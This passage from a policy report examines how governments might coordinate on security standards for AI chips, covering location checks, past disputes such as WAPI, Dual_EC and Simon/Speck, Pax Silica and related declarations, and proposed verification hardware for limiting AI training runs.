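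### Would safeguards satisfy a foreign buyer?

Publishing the location software, as Caliptra's developers publish theirs, would answer part of the objection. Any government could confirm that the program only signs random numbers, and could use attestation to confirm that a chip was running it. But governments still couldn't check the closed firmware around the program, where a suspicious government would expect to find a backdoor.

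Giving the owner control helps protect against hidden updates. Caliptra's rule that owners can refuse firmware could extend to the location feature. The owner could also decide when the chip answers location requests and log each one. But smugglers would have the same control, and they will all refuse if refusing has no consequences. If a refusal leads to a report to the Commerce Department, however, the owner's consent is not entirely free. A reasonable compromise would let the chip keep running at full speed whatever the owner decides, but treat a refusal as grounds for an inspection.

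A third party could limit how much anyone learns. For example, an accredited company in a neutral country could run the landmark servers and tell the exporter only whether a chip had passed. Several such companies could check the same chip, so that no single government could corrupt the result by pressuring one of them. The buyer would still depend on American officials to decide which locations are approved, and a later US law could change those rules.

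China would probably refuse even with all these safeguards, because it mainly objects to the purpose of the pings, which is to help the United States keep chips out of China. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip measures to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states matter more here as buyers, because they can legally import the most advanced chips and China cannot. They may accept location checks in return for easier access, provided that they can inspect the software and that it cannot switch anything off.

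An international standard would therefore do better to define how a chip can prove its location than to require every chip to do so. It could specify the format of the request and the signed reply, the assumed speed of light in the network, and how to calculate and report the uncertainty. It could also require the feature to be off by default and unable to affect the chip's other functions. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur would then know exactly what the chip reports and to whom. Export licenses and purchase contracts could decide who has to turn the feature on, so a hospital in Ohio would not have to run a feature meant to catch smugglers in Southeast Asia.

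## Why have governments disagreed over hardware security standards?

Governments disagreed over standards for encryption and roots of trust long before anyone proposed location checks for AI chips. They had two main reasons: a standard based on a country's own technology earns money for that country's companies, and a foreign standard might contain a weakness that a foreign intelligence agency knows how to exploit.

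### Two countries, two standards

Suppose countries A and B have each developed a standard for the security chip in AI servers. If both adopt the same standard, both gain because manufacturers can sell one product in both markets. The country whose standard is chosen gains 5, because its companies already build to it and collect license fees, while the other gains 3. If each country keeps its own standard, each gains 1.

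Now suppose each country thinks there is a 10% chance that the other's standard hides a weakness, which would mean a loss of 30. The expected loss from adopting the foreign standard is 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the value of adopting it falls from 3 to 0.

| Outcome | A and B without suspicion | A and B with suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's standard | 5 and 3 | 5 and 0 |
| Both use B's standard | 3 and 5 | 0 and 5 |
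| Each keeps its own | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Without suspicion, A and B may argue for years about whose standard to use, but either would rather give in than have no agreement. Suspicion makes giving in worse than no agreement, so both keep their own standards and together gain 2 instead of 8, even if both standards are sound.

If *g* is what a country gains by adopting the other's standard instead of keeping its own, and *L* is the loss from a hidden weakness, it should accept only if the probability *p* of a weakness satisfies:

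*p* < *g* / *L*

Here *g* is 3 − 1 = 2 and *L* is 30, so the limit is about 6.7%. When a common standard brings little benefit, even slight suspicion is enough to prevent agreement.

The winner could compensate the loser, such as by offering trade concessions. In this example, that could work up to a suspicion of 20%, where their joint gain of 8 − 30*p* falls to the 2 they would have without agreement. But a country that offers a lot to get its encryption adopted abroad gives the other side a new reason to be suspicious.

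### China's wireless standard

Wi-Fi follows the 802.11 standards of the IEEE, an engineering association based in the United States. In May 2003 China issued national standards that required wireless network equipment sold there to use a different security method, WAPI. China's industry ministry objected that Wi-Fi's early encryption, WEP, was inadequate, according to Consortium Standards Bulletin (2004). The objection had merit, since researchers had shown in 2001 how to recover WEP's keys.

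WAPI's licensing terms are harder to explain by security concerns. WAPI used a secret encryption algorithm, and foreign makers could get it only through about two dozen Chinese companies chosen by the government, some of which were potential competitors. *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer, 2005), a law article, suggests that the government could have licensed WAPI directly to every maker on equal terms. That would have protected Chinese networks just as well, so commercial interest probably explains the government's choice.

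Intel announced that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. In March 2004 three senior US officials wrote to a Chinese vice premier that China would be the only country to mandate a specific encryption standard for general consumer use (Rollins (2004), *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi*). The following month China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise the standard, WAPI, in response to comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies (USTR (2004)).

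China then submitted WAPI to ISO, where it competed with 802.11i, the IEEE's replacement for WEP. In March 2006, 86% of members favored 802.11i and 22% favored WAPI, according to InformationWeek; members could support both. Some members objected that China had developed WAPI in private and had not disclosed some of its security algorithms. Others pointed out that it did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment. New Zealand's standards body nevertheless thought parts of WAPI could be valuable additions to the international standard.

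The Chinese group behind WAPI accused 802.11i's supporters of spreading false information (CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006)). In June, China walked out of the meeting ISO had arranged to hear its appeal, according to Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006).

The dispute continued after the vote. In *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), the China National Body refused to make 802.11i a national standard because of its "security loopholes and structural weaknesses", but did not identify any. In 2017, researchers at KU Leuven found a serious flaw in 802.11i's key exchange, although software updates could fix it.

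By 2009 China was promoting WAPI less openly. Officials told the US government that they would approve phones with Wi-Fi only if the phones also supported WAPI, and that no written rule required this (WTO's *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009)). Phone makers therefore had to support both standards to sell Wi-Fi phones in China. This was possible because a phone can switch between two security methods, but a server's root of trust is much harder to duplicate.

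### Trusted-computing chips

China had a stronger security argument against the TPM, because a government that distrusts the chip's maker cannot rely on any attestation the chip signs. According to ECIPE, a European think tank, China's encryption regulator began treating TPMs as core encryption products in 2007, which barred foreign and foreign-owned companies from making or selling them there. China developed its own Trusted Cryptography Module, which does much the same job with Chinese ciphers.

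American companies wanted to sell the same chip everywhere, while the Chinese government wanted control over both the ciphers and the manufacturers. Its rule also protected Chinese chipmakers from competition, so it is difficult to separate the desire for control from protectionism. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes a similar conflict within Chinese policy. It says Beijing required companies to preserve government access to encrypted data, which discouraged the use of commercial encryption, but later loosened some restrictions to help the digital economy. A foreign company that accepted a Chinese module might therefore worry about access by the Chinese government, just as China worried about access by the American government.

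Engineers have since resolved part of the conflict, but not the question of who may manufacture the chips. Version 2.0 of the TPM specification lets makers choose among several cryptographic algorithms, including China's SM2, SM3 and SM4, so chips can share the same commands and still use national cryptography. The international standard for cryptographic modules also allows national algorithms.

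### A random number generator with a hidden key

Dual_EC, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA), greatly increased suspicion of American standards. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

Dual_EC has a secret internal state and two public constants, *P* and *Q*. It multiplies the state by *Q* to produce an output, and by *P* to produce the next state. As an illustration with ordinary numbers, suppose *Q* is 7, *P* is 35 and the state is 3. The output is 3 × 7 = 21, and the next state is 3 × 35 = 105. Someone who knows that *P* is 5 times *Q* can multiply the output by 5 to get the next state, 105, and then predict every later output.

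Anyone can divide 35 by 7 to find the 5, but in Dual_EC *P* and *Q* are points on an elliptic curve, and nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent division with them. Whoever chose the constants could have chosen the secret multiplier first and kept it. The real generator also discards a small part of each output, but an attacker can recover the missing part by trying about 65,000 possibilities.

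ISO standardized the random number generator Dual_EC in November 2005, before NIST did (Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*). Two years later, mathematicians in private industry showed that it could contain a backdoor. Nobody could prove from the design alone that the NSA had kept the secret number needed to use it.

The documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 made the suspicion much more credible. According to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a 2017 Reuters report, the documents described how the agency had guided Dual_EC through four ISO meetings, and included a budget request to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Reuters also reported that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to include Dual_EC in a widely used software kit. ISO and other bodies then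 withdrew their support for the generator.

In this case, the NSA wanted other people to use a generator that it could probably predict, and commercial rivalry had little to do with it. ISO's members approved the generator without detecting the danger. After that, delegates had reason to raise their estimate of *p* for anything the agency proposed.

### Two ciphers from the same agency

The NSA's next proposal came in 2014, when the US delegation asked ISO to standardize Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power. The agency said it wanted commercial suppliers to build the ciphers into equipment it could buy, which suppliers were more likely to do if the ciphers were an international standard.

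Critics asked how the NSA had chosen the number of rounds in Simon and Speck. Rounds are the repeated steps in which a cipher scrambles data. Researchers usually break shortened versions of a cipher first, and the share of rounds left unbroken is its security margin. If a cipher has 40 rounds and the best attack breaks 30, the margin is 25%. In 2017 the designers wrote that the margin was above 25% for every version. ISO experts used the designers' figures to calculate margins of 12.5% to 27.8% for most versions of Simon, and no more than 18.2% for Speck. The designers replied that the experts had misread a deliberately cautious estimate, and they revised that estimate.

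The NSA attested that it knew of no way to exploit the ciphers. But at a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, its representatives declined to say whether they knew of attacks beyond the published ones. By then the agency had dropped the smaller and weaker versions.

ISO tries to reach general agreement before it adopts a standard. *Standard Setting* (Vaidyanathan, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) explains that many standards bodies let a large majority decide when general agreement fails. At this stage the proposal needed support from two-thirds of the countries that did not abstain.

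| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favor | Two-thirds reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% | No |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% | Yes |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% | No |

The objections continued after the second ballot, so the committee held a third. In April 2018, at a meeting in Wuhan, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

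US allies including Germany, Japan and Israel opposed the proposal, while Russia had supported it in an early consultation. Even a British delegate who favored the ciphers said that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent". The benefits were also small, so countries did not need proof of a backdoor to refuse. Curtis Dukes, the former head of the NSA's defensive division, told Reuters that similar ciphers already existed and that the need for new ones was theoretical.

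The committee said the cancellation was not a judgment on the ciphers' security. In November 2018 ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio identification tags, which companies and armies attach to goods to track them (NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*). A different committee handled these standards, and a weakness in a tag usually does much less harm than one in a general encryption standard.

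### What the chip industry agreed on

Countries on both sides of the WAPI dispute have nevertheless agreed on some principles. The World Semiconductor Council brings together the chip industry associations of China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Under its encryption principles of May 2013, governments should generally not regulate encryption in widely available commercial products (reproduced in Semiconductor Industry Association, 2013).

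Under the principles, regulation, where necessary, should not favor particular technologies, discriminate against foreign products or force companies to hand over intellectual property. Approval procedures should be transparent and predictable. The principles also encourage international standards such as the Common Criteria, although China has never joined the arrangement for recognizing its certificates. The principles allow narrow exceptions, including some export controls.

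According to the association, the governments and authorities of all six regions endorsed the principles. At a 2014 meeting that included China, the European Commission and the United States, they again committed to "encourage" one another to observe the principles (Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors' *Chairman's Summary* (2014)). That is a weak promise, with no inspections or penalties. The Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors' *Chairman's Summary* (2015) lists delegations from every region except China.

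China's Encryption Law, in force since 2020, exempts encryption in mass consumer products from import licensing and export controls, according to the law firm Han Kun and a legal commentary on LexBlog. But other encryption that affects national security or the public interest can still need an import license. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE complained in 2020 that draft rules under the law were too broad, and the U.S. Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide* still lists unique national standards among China's trade barriers.

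The exemption helped makers of phones and laptops. It probably does little for AI chips, because data center GPUs are not mass consumer products. It is unclear how much the principles contributed to the exemption, since China had its own economic reasons to relax the rules.

In June 2026 the World Semiconductor Council (2026), where Chinese and American executives still meet, again asked governments to bring their encryption rules into line with the principles. It also welcomed the governments' plan for a workshop that October and asked them to focus it on semiconductor standards and regulations.

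### What trade law requires

World Trade Organization rules are binding, unlike the council's principles. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on the relevant international standard if one exists. A member may depart from the standard if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective, such as national security.

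To count as a technical regulation, a measure must apply to an identifiable group of products, specify their characteristics and be mandatory. Cromer argues that the WAPI requirement met all three conditions. A voluntary standard does not meet the third, so a government can promote a national standard for AI chips without breaking this rule as long as compliance is voluntary.

These rules make ISO votes more important. In 2003 China could argue that the existing international standard was ineffective because WEP was weak. That argument became harder to make once ISO had adopted 802.11i. WTO judges have also ruled that an international standard does not need unanimous support, so a country can be bound by one it voted against. But the complaining country must prove that the standard would meet the other country's objectives, which is difficult when the objective is protection from a secret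 backdoor.

The WTO's main agreement on trade in goods has a separate security exception, which lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. For example, China would not have to publish sensitive evidence behind a finding like the one against Micron. The exception also covers certain actions that a member considers necessary for its security, such as those taken in war or another emergency in international relations.

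In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that judges may examine whether such an emergency exists. The United States maintains that each country decides this for itself. Even a clear ruling might have little effect, because the losing government can block it by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

Government purchases mostly fall under a separate WTO agreement, which China has not joined. A Chinese ministry can therefore specify a domestic security chip for its own servers without much legal risk. It is less clear whether the same applies to a company that builds a data center with a state subsidy and sells computing time to the public.

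### The interests behind AI chips

China has applied such a policy to AI chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told new data center projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

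This policy supports Chinese chipmakers, but it also protects data centers from losing their supply, a real risk under US export controls. A better security test would not remove either motive, so an American GPU could pass every examination by a Chinese laboratory and still be ineligible.

US export controls and China's exclusion both reduce the commercial benefit of a common standard, because passing a shared security test cannot open a market that either government has closed. If *g* in the game falls from 2 to 0.5, the highest acceptable suspicion falls from 6.7% to 1.7%. Disputes such as the one over NVIDIA's H20 also make each side more suspicious.

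Export controls can even keep engineers out of standards meetings. After the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technology with its engineers there. In 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing such discussions for many kinds of standards work, and it widened the rule in 2022.

Intelligence agencies have to choose between exploiting a flaw in an AI chip abroad and reporting it to protect data centers at home. The United States has a formal procedure for making this choice, but outsiders rarely learn what the government decided about a particular flaw. Having a civilian agency propose standards is not enough to gain other countries' trust, because NIST, a civilian agency, published Dual_EC. Foreign experts would also need to know who designed each part of a standard and how they chose the constants.

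Chipmakers want the same rules in every market, but they don't want to reveal their designs to get them. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in 2013 that governments were requiring companies to disclose trade secrets in exchange for market access, and that the secrets might leak to local competitors. But a government worried about backdoors wants access to those designs. A chipmaker may also benefit if customers can check its products only with the chipmaker's software, since customers would then find it harder to change suppliers.

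Countries that make no advanced AI chips choose between American hardware, whose supply depends on US export policy, and Chinese hardware, which may bring similar risks. They can rarely inspect either thoroughly. Oxman (2026) told a US House hearing that China's technology was increasingly competitive, especially in developing markets, and cited a report that Huawei was seeking AI chip customers in the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

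Competition for these buyers gives them some influence over standards. A data center operator in Malaysia has no national chip design to promote, and would benefit from checking American and Chinese chips with the same program. If importers made support for a shared program a condition of large orders, a chipmaker that refused would risk losing sales to its rival.

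## Which groups of countries are coordinating now?

New agreements among governments on AI mostly cover supply chains or AI models, and none is known to have produced a security requirement or test for AI chips. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership that had 25 signatories by August 2026, works on supply chains, and a network of government AI institutes tests models. Formal standards bodies, where both China and the United States vote, have done more on hardware security, but their main hardware standards are not specific to AI chips.

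### Pax Silica

Seven countries founded Pax Silica on December 12, 2025: the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), an American think tank. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new signatories in the week of a June 2026 summit in Washington. ITIF, another American think tank, gives a total of 25 in its timeline, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*.

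The EU signed that same week. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a way to strengthen chip supplies and create business for European companies. The Commission confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France was among the sharpest critics and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

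Pax Silica covers minerals, energy, factories and data centers as well as chips. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the founding declaration mentions "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once. A reliable supply also doesn't guarantee that the chips are secure. If a Japanese ministry received every American GPU it ordered on time, Pax Silica would have achieved its aim, but the ministry would still need attestation, certificates or its own tests to check whether the firmware was genuine.

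The projects closest to hardware security deal with cargo. IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) describes Pax Pass, a platform US officials announced at the June summit, which will start in Panama and speed up shipments of valuable AI products. In August the State Department invited bids for a similar system, the Silicon Highway, with awards of up to $50 million. It would use cryptography to verify shipments and process qualifying cargo faster. The department left bidders to propose their own technical standards, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). By mid-November the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won an award.

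Such a system checks a crate's records but not the firmware of the machines inside. A server could still arrive with correct records if somebody had altered its management controller at the factory. Record checks and firmware checks would work well together. The maker could put the public keys of the server's devices in the shipping record, and on arrival the buyer could ask each device to sign a random number along with its firmware measurements. A swapped GPU or one with altered firmware would fail the check. The Trusted Computing Group already has a format for listing a computer's components, called a platform certificate.

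The Pax Silica Fund could provide money. In March 2026, the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into the fund, which is meant for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved. IFP's proposed research program on verifiable AI hardware would cost 12% of the $250 million.

Pax Silica seems unlikely to produce binding security rules. By August, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. According to MLex, they favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation in that statement. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, calls it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". Members could still agree on a common purchasing standard, because each government can apply one to its own orders without passing a law.

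### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US State Department said the declaration gave the group "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

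That baseline defines sensitive technologies as the goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities essential to AI supply chains, including technologies whose theft or illegal transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or economic leverage. Its definition of critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories worry about disruption or hostile control of these systems and exposure of the data that passes through them.

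An H100 would probably count as a sensitive technology, and a data center full of them as critical infrastructure. But the definitions also seem to cover software that runs cranes at a container port. Secure boot and confidential computing reduce the risks of hostile control and exposed data, so a hardware standard would fit the declaration's purpose. But the accounts from Times of Oman, Radar Digital (*U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026) and the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) (*美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, 2026) mention no technical standard, test or certificate.

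The declaration is a political commitment. It creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital, and no common list of controlled technologies, according to 观察者网. Each government decides how to apply the definitions, so one signatory could ban a company's servers while another buys them.

The signatories plan five working groups, on innovation-friendly policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation, secure supply chain hubs, and security and resilience. The last group would be the natural place to develop a hardware standard. It could start with a common list of questions for server makers: which devices on the board support attestation, whether the owner can refuse an update, and which attacks the maker treats as out of scope. At least eight of the ten countries already recognize one another's Common Criteria certificates. The United Arab Emirates, one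 of the largest foreign buyers of American AI chips, is not part of that arrangement.

Before the ceremony, European governments raised concerns about vague definitions, a dispute over the term "superintelligence" and risks to the EU's freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Some governments asked for objective criteria because they feared that Washington could use broad terms to press allies into new restrictions. Technical criteria, such as a chip's computing power or its ability to change other devices' firmware, would partly address this concern.

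The dispute over the word was partly about style, but also about law, because the US government wanted to write "super intelligence" and the EU's AI Act regulates "artificial intelligence". A different term could have created legal uncertainty. A footnote in the final text explains that the two terms mean the same thing to some participants. The Commission did not get authority to sign in time for the ceremony, but US officials expected it to sign later that week, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

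### China's objection and its alternatives

China's foreign ministry spokesperson replied the day after the ceremony that AI is the common wealth of all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, published on November 25, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and make the signatories' own companies lose markets. The article still referred to the United States and nine others, so the Europeans may not have signed by then.

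The declaration does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times notes, but it refers to economic coercion and non-market practices, both common American complaints about Chinese policy. The newspaper is right about costs, because a chipmaker that has to satisfy two sets of tests pays for both. The same argument applies to China's own exclusion of foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers. China also has no technical requirement to object to yet. If the security working group wrote one that any company could meet and any competent laboratory could test, the accusation of exclusion would be less convincing.

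China promotes bodies with a wider membership. In October 2023 it announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the government wanted to base in Shanghai. An action plan published at the same time called for compatible standards for AI and computing power, and for work through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. As founder and host, China would have about as much influence over the organization as the United States has over Pax Silica. China's proposals emphasize access and development and contain no security requirements for chips.

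### The groups that test models

Other governments are coordinating on AI models. On November 9, 2026, in Paris, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor China signed.

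The declaration's signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, supported by shared technical standards. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include red-team protocols and benchmarking tools. The declaration contains no commitments on hardware, and neither NVIDIA nor AMD signed it.

Hardware evidence would make these evaluations more useful. Suppose a Japanese institute tests a model, and a Canadian hospital later rents a model that its supplier says is the same one. The institute could publish a hash of the model's weights with its results, and the supplier's server could attest that it had loaded weights with that hash. The shared format would need one extra field, and the two countries would need to agree on how to read the attestation. Japan and the United Kingdom signed both the Paris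 and San Francisco declarations, so they are well placed to propose these changes in either group.

The Paris signatories also want to use the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to make test results easier to compare. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and took its present name in December 2025. In joint exercises, the institutes have run the same tests on the same models in several languages. In 2025 they also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

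One purpose of the exercises was to learn how much results depend on the details of a test. Results from laboratories that attack chips also depend on these details, as the leakage test with 5,000 and 20,000 recordings showed. The network could therefore be a good example to follow in comparing hardware laboratories, but its exercises have covered only AI models and agents. Testing chips would take different specialists and equipment.

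### ISO, IEC and the ITU

ISO and IEC write their information technology standards in a joint committee called JTC 1, where each participating country's standards body has one vote. Its subcommittee 27 handles security, including the Common Criteria and the standards for cryptographic modules, and subcommittee 42 handles AI. China and the United States take part in both subcommittees.

Chinese proposals have succeeded at ISO despite the dispute over WAPI. ISO has added the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 to its cryptographic standards. In 2021 it published ISO/IEC 27070, which began as a Chinese proposal and sets requirements for virtual roots of trust. These let each virtual machine on a server have something like its own TPM. The standard applies to cloud servers in general, so it could help protect the host side of an AI server, but it does not specify how a GPU should prove its state.

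Subcommittee 42 addressed AI chips directly in 2024, when it published ISO/IEC TR 17903, an overview of computing devices for machine learning. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. The subcommittee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization manages AI. Subcommittee 27 has worked on ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on threats to AI systems, such as tampering with training data.

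The ITU has 194 member states, and its technical recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. One recommendation, F.748.11 from 2020, defines metrics for comparing processors that run deep neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models. These metrics cover performance but not resistance to attack.

Countries could adopt an existing industry specification instead of writing a new ISO standard, which can take three years. JTC 1 lets approved industry bodies submit finished specifications for national bodies to vote on, which is how the TPM became ISO/IEC 11889. DMTF used this route for Redfish, its specification for managing servers, and could do the same with SPDM, the attestation protocol that both NVIDIA and AMD support. National bodies would then be voting on a text that engineers have already tried in real products.

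| Forum | Members | Is China in it? | Output relevant to hardware security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories in August 2026 | No | Projects to verify cargo |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 governments | No | Two definitions; a planned working group on security |
| Paris Declaration | 9 governments and 9 companies | No | None; covers models |
| Network of AI institutes | 10 founding members | No | None; tests models and agents |
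| ISO/IEC JTC 1 | National standards bodies | Yes | Common Criteria, TPM, cryptographic modules, virtual roots of trust |
| ITU | 194 states | Yes | Performance benchmark for AI processors |

### Who should be a member?

A group writing a security standard for AI hardware could admit only allies, admit China as well, or admit every country. Allies can share unpublished vulnerabilities and accept the findings of one another's laboratories, but they would still have to persuade other countries to use their standard.

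If China joined, the countries that design most AI chips could settle their differences directly. Their companies already meet and agree on principles through the World Semiconductor Council, although its principles on encryption are weak. But countries in such a group would be unlikely to tell one another about unpublished attacks, and countries that only buy chips, such as Malaysia or Kenya, would have no say in how they can check the chips.

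Buyers have a vote in ISO and the ITU, but large groups have more trouble agreeing, especially if every member has a veto. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a draft. The chance that all *n* members accept it is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 60% for ten members, 28% for 25 and less than 0.01% for 194. Requiring only a two-thirds majority avoids most of this difficulty, but an outvoted country may ignore the standard, as China did with 802.11i.

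In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), the researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a different criterion for membership. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency certified that it regulated frontier AI adequately. In principle, access would depend on a country's laws rather than its alliances.

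The agreement is mainly meant to keep chips away from countries that do not regulate their use, and less to make the chips hard to attack. It would still need secure hardware so that exporting countries could check that certified importers had kept their chips and were using them as declared. It would become less effective as Chinese chips improved, because countries that failed certification could buy those instead. The Commission's reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that even close allies would object if the United States decided who qualified. An independent agency would reduce that problem, but the United States would have to accept the agency's decisions about U.S. exports.

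### Beginning with a bloc

The history of the Common Criteria supports starting with a small group of allies. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first recognition agreement in 1998. The following year, ISO published the criteria as an international standard. China now uses the text these five allies produced, but they have not persuaded China to trust their laboratories.

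The San Francisco signatories could have a similar effect through their purchases. They include the United States, where NVIDIA and AMD design their chips, and South Korea, whose companies make most of the fast memory those chips need. If the ten governments bought only servers that attest in a common format, manufacturers would probably build it into every server, as Supermicro did with unique passwords. The ten could also warn one another about new attacks. Chinese law would make it difficult for researchers in China to share such warnings.

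The case against a bloc is that its purpose would make outsiders distrust its standard. Pax Silica exists largely to reduce dependence on China, so Beijing would suspect a hidden weakness or a trade barrier in anything the group wrote. In the earlier two-country example, a suspicion of 6.7% was enough to prevent agreement. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some people describe Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could control bottlenecks in the chip supply. A security label from such a club could keep out Chinese products regardless of their quality. China might respond with its own label, and importers would have to choose between the two.

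Some members may have doubts too. Ding Chun of Fudan University in Shanghai told Tao that Europe could become subject to American legal restrictions and have to buy more American technology. As a Chinese academic quoted in a state newspaper, Ding is not a neutral judge of European interests, but French critics have made a similar argument.

A small group is the right place for accepting another country's laboratory results and warning it about unpublished flaws, because both require trust. Drafting standards and test methods requires less trust. If the ten countries in the bloc drafted them in ISO from the beginning, Chinese experts could criticize and vote on them, and a laboratory in Indonesia could use them without its government joining Pax Silica. The drafting would take longer, and American delegates would have to justify their technical choices to Chinese experts, as they have had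 to do with German and Japanese experts since Dual_EC.

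## Could rival governments trust the same hardware or the same test?

No device exists that both the United States and China would trust to check AI compute. Researchers have proposed that the two governments either design and manufacture one together, or each bring their own equipment and connect it so that neither can easily cheat. The second approach could be ready sooner, but nobody has built a complete version of either.

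Suppose the American and Chinese governments agree to declare every large training run, and American inspectors want to check a data center in Shanghai. The inspectors need a device whose readings they can trust even though the data center's staff could open or replace it. The Chinese government needs to know that the device isn't sending model weights or military secrets to Washington. China will suspect espionage if Americans build the device, and the Americans will suspect false readings if China builds it. Chinese inspectors at a data center in Texas would face the same problem. Ordinary attestation doesn't solve this problem, because an American company issues the certificates and researchers have extracted attestation keys from host processors with cheap equipment.

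The problem became more pressing on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, and IFP later counted more than 1,300 names. The statement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

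Amodo considers verification a necessary tool because it would let the United States and China pace AI development without relying on each other's word. IFP recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Building one device together

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device called a flexHEG, developed in a study for the British research agency ARIA. The device adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor. The enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to break in, the enclosure erases the secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The enclosure's sensors work independently of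 the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model on 100,000 such chips, and each chip performs 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The guarantee processors exchange signed counts and add them together, for a total of 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If the agreed limit is 10<sup>27</sup>, the American verifier receives a signed statement that the run stayed below it. The statement does not reveal the exact total or anything about the model or its data.

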